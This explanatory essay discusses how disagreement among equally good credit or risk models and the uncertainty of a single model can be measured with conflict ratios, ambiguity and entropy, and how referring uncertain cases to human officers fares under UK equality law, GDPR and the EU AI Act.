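Even if the argument succeeds, the applicant may never hear about the disagreement. Under Articles 11 and 13, the information goes to authorities and to the organisation using the system. The applicant's own right to information comes from the GDPR. Sargeant and colleagues cite a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria for the view that an explanation must be complete enough for her to verify the decision's accuracy and see how the method led to the result. Such an explanation would help her understand model A, but it is harder to read this requirement as a duty to tell her about model B, which the bank may not have used to decide her case.

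### Measuring the conflict over one person

Frohnapfel and colleagues propose two measures. The conflict ratio describes how divided a set of good models is about one person. If *n*₁ of the models say yes and *n*₀ say no, it is

*c*(*x*) = min(*n*₁, *n*₀) / (*n*₁ + *n*₀).

The conflict ratio is 0 when the models are unanimous and 0.5 when they split evenly. If 70 of 100 models would accept an applicant, her ratio is 0.3. The ratio ranks people in the same order as self-consistency. Cooper and colleagues used a self-consistency threshold of 0.75, which corresponds to a conflict ratio of roughly 0.15.

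The second measure, δ-ambiguity, describes a whole set of people. It is the share of them whose conflict ratio is greater than a chosen level δ:

*A*_δ = (number of people with *c*(*x*) > δ) / (number of people).

When δ is 0, this measure is the ambiguity of Marx and colleagues, which counts everyone for whom at least one model gives a different prediction. When δ is 0.4, it counts only people on whom the models are almost evenly split. The bank could use the first figure to see how many applicants might have received a different decision, and the second to see how many decisions were close to chance.

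Both measures require a collection of good models, and the experiments tested how to build one with little computation. The first experiment used artificial data. Half of the points lay where the two possible labels were equally common, so their true conflict ratio was 0.5, while the ratio for the rest was 0. The researchers trained 10,000 decision trees, which classify a case through a series of simple questions about it, on the same 8,000 records, varying only the settings and the random seed. The trees' predictions were too similar, so they missed a lot of the conflict. Using only 200 trees worked much better when each was trained on its own random draw of 800 of those records.

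The second experiment used American census data to predict whether people had a job, with 253 trees for each method. Changing only the settings and the seed again revealed the fewest conflicts. Resampling the records worked well, revealing even more people with ratios above 0.4 than training every tree on fresh records did. A bank that retrains its model with a few new random seeds and sees little disagreement should therefore not conclude that its decisions are stable.

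On the COMPAS data, the ambiguity estimated from 500 trees was 48%, close to the 52% from an exhaustive list of more than two million. The match was less close at higher values of δ, where the small collections overstated the conflict on two datasets and understated it on a third. The difference arises partly because an exhaustive list gives equal weight to models a developer would be unlikely to produce.

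In the first two experiments, a tree counted as a good model if its accuracy was within ten percentage points of the best tree's, ten times the margin that Marx and colleagues allowed. On the employment data the best tree was right 77.6% of the time, so the set could include a tree that was right only 67.6% of the time and made about 45% more errors. A bank could fairly object that a model this much worse is not a real alternative to the one it uses, and a regulator would have to set a margin before these ratios could be compared between banks.

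Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend that organisations use conflict ratios to find the people on whom models disagree most, and add human oversight in those cases. They say this goes beyond what the Act requires. Their recommendation is the closest that legal scholarship on the Act has come to endorsing the bank's referral rule, but they tested only how to detect disputed cases, not whether humans decide them well.

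### Is it lawful to treat uncertain cases differently?

A referral rule can send some groups to the officer more often than others. Sargeant and colleagues examine this under the UK's Equality Act 2010, using one model's uncertainty instead of disagreement between models. They measure uncertainty by entropy. If a model gives an applicant a probability *p* of repaying, the entropy is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

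With two possible answers, entropy is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when it gives each answer a 50% probability. An entropy threshold then works like Chow's rule. For example, intervening when entropy is above 0.72 is the same as intervening when the model is less than 80% confident.

Groups with few or incomplete records tend to get less certain predictions. This uncertainty may be real, or it may come from poor calibration. Suppose a model gives 100 applicants from a small minority each a 60% chance of repaying, but 85 of them would repay. A bank that refers everyone below 80% confidence to an officer would refer all 100, although a well-calibrated model could have approved them immediately. A model can be poorly calibrated for a minority and still be well calibrated across all applicants.

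Withholding uncertain predictions can also widen gaps among the people whom the model still judges. Sargeant and colleagues draw here on earlier research, the best known being a 2021 paper by Erik Jones and colleagues. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* found that withholding uncertain predictions could raise average accuracy while lowering it for the group the model already served worst. This happens when the model is confidently wrong about people in that group. If it judges 60 of 100 people in a group correctly, including 21 of the 30 it is least sure of, then withholding those 30 predictions lowers its accuracy for the group from 60% to 56% (39 of the remaining 70). The paper also found that withholding predictions helped every group when the model started out about equally accurate for all of them.

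The Equality Act covers both lending, as a service to the public, and public functions such as policing and criminal justice. Direct discrimination, one of two kinds the Act distinguishes, means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, and a good motive is no defence. Sargeant and colleagues think a referral threshold is unlikely to count as direct discrimination. Courts have looked for a very close match between a criterion and the characteristic, as with pregnancy and sex. Entropy depends on many things besides group membership, including how much data the model has and how well it fits.

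Indirect discrimination is the greater risk. It arises when a neutral rule puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage and the organisation can't justify it. The threshold is such a rule. According to Sargeant and colleagues, members of some groups more often face manual review, longer waits and the differing habits of individual loan officers, while others get a quick and consistent answer.

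Suppose 200 of the bank's 1,000 applicants belong to an ethnic minority, and its two models disagree about 48 of them and about 72 of the other 800. The bank then refers 24% of the minority applicants and 9% of the rest. Those 48 people have a plausible complaint about delay. But if the officer is right about 70% of the disputed cases in both groups and model A is right about half, referral also helps the minority applicants more, adding nearly five correct decisions per 100 of them, compared with fewer than two per 100 of the others. If the officer were right about only 40% of the minority's disputed cases, that group would wait longer and get less accurate decisions.

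The bank can't assume it knows which group its rule will affect, because this varies from task to task. To find out, it needs to know its applicants' sex and ethnicity. The European Parliament and Council of the EU have made this easier by extending a narrow permission to organisations that use AI systems, which lets them process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

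If a claimant shows a particular disadvantage, the bank has to show that its rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Reducing wrongful refusals would be such an aim. The rule must serve that aim, which means officers must make fewer mistakes on the referred cases than the bank would otherwise make. The rule must also be reasonably necessary. Sargeant and colleagues name three alternatives that a court might consider less discriminatory: recalibrating the model, setting different thresholds for different groups, and selective friction.

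The second of these carries its own risk. A bank that refers a woman at 75% confidence and a man at 80% treats them differently because of their sex. That looks like direct discrimination against one of them, and good intentions would not be a defence. Recalibration is a much safer remedy, and it also removes referrals that served no purpose.

Their second case study, on predicting reoffending, is hypothetical but draws on real tools such as Corvus IOM Case, which West Yorkshire Police use to grade people as low, medium or high risk. A public body has a further duty to consider equality before buying such a system and while using it. In the *Bridges* case, the Court of Appeal held, without requiring proof of bias, that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether their facial recognition software was biased. By the same reasoning, a police force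 that adopted a referral rule without checking whom it referred might break the law even if referral rates turned out to be equal across groups. Private lenders have no equivalent duty.

It is harder to argue that an unaided human decision disadvantages someone in criminal justice than in lending. Sargeant and colleagues themselves describe such a decision as the constitutional baseline in criminal justice. A defendant whose judge sees no score gets the process that every defendant used to get, so she is worse off only if the score would have improved the judge's decision. However, a wrongly strict sentence does more harm than a wrongly refused loan.

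### Warning the officer or withholding the prediction

Sargeant and colleagues prefer selective friction to abstention on legal grounds, because flagging an uncertain prediction, unlike withholding it, loses no information and puts everyone through the same process. They don't claim that friction is always lawful, and the table lists their concerns about each possible outcome of a flagged loan application.

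| The model's uncertain prediction | The officer's decision | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Refuse | She may have followed a biased model in spite of the flag |
| Lend | Refuse | She may have acted on prejudice, or on dislike of uncertain predictions |
| Lend | Lend | She may have approved without thinking, and a default would hurt both sides |
| Refuse | Lend | She may have supplied what the model lacked, but there is little evidence that officers do so reliably |

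They find the second outcome the most troubling, because the applicant would have got the loan if the bank had followed the model. To show that people override models badly, they cite Angelova and colleagues. They describe this as evidence about lenders, but it concerns bail judges, so it is a reason for caution about loan officers but doesn't measure how well loan officers override models.

On a disputed case, model A's answer is no better than a coin toss, so the officer loses nothing useful if the bank withholds it. Sargeant and colleagues suggest that even an uncertain prediction can help someone decide more accurately. That may be true of a well-calibrated model that is 65% confident, but it is a weak argument against withholding model A's answer on disputed cases.

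The argument about equal treatment assumes that a human decides every case with the model's help. If the bank's models decide 880 applications alone, officers see only the other 120, whether or not those files carry a flag. Those 120 applicants still wait longer and depend on which officer they get. Friction would put all 1,000 applicants through the same process only if officers reviewed every file, an expense the referral rule is meant to avoid.

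Evidence on how people use doubtful predictions also counts against friction. In Bondi and colleagues' wildlife experiment, showing people the AI's prediction along with the message that it had deferred lowered their accuracy by about three percentage points, which would mean three or four fewer correct decisions on 120 disputed applicants. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study also did worse when they saw bad predictions than when the system withheld them, but those predictions carried no warning, so this is weaker evidence about friction. Neither study involved loans or criminal sentences.

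This evidence affects the legal test as well as the quality of decisions. If a less discriminatory alternative leads to more errors, it may not achieve the bank's aim, and the bank could then argue that withholding the prediction is reasonably necessary. The bank would need its own figures to support this. It could show the prediction with a flag in a random half of disputed files, withhold it in the rest, and compare errors and waiting times for each protected group. Sargeant and colleagues call for research on part of this question, whether uncertainty flags lead people to override a model more often for some groups than for others.
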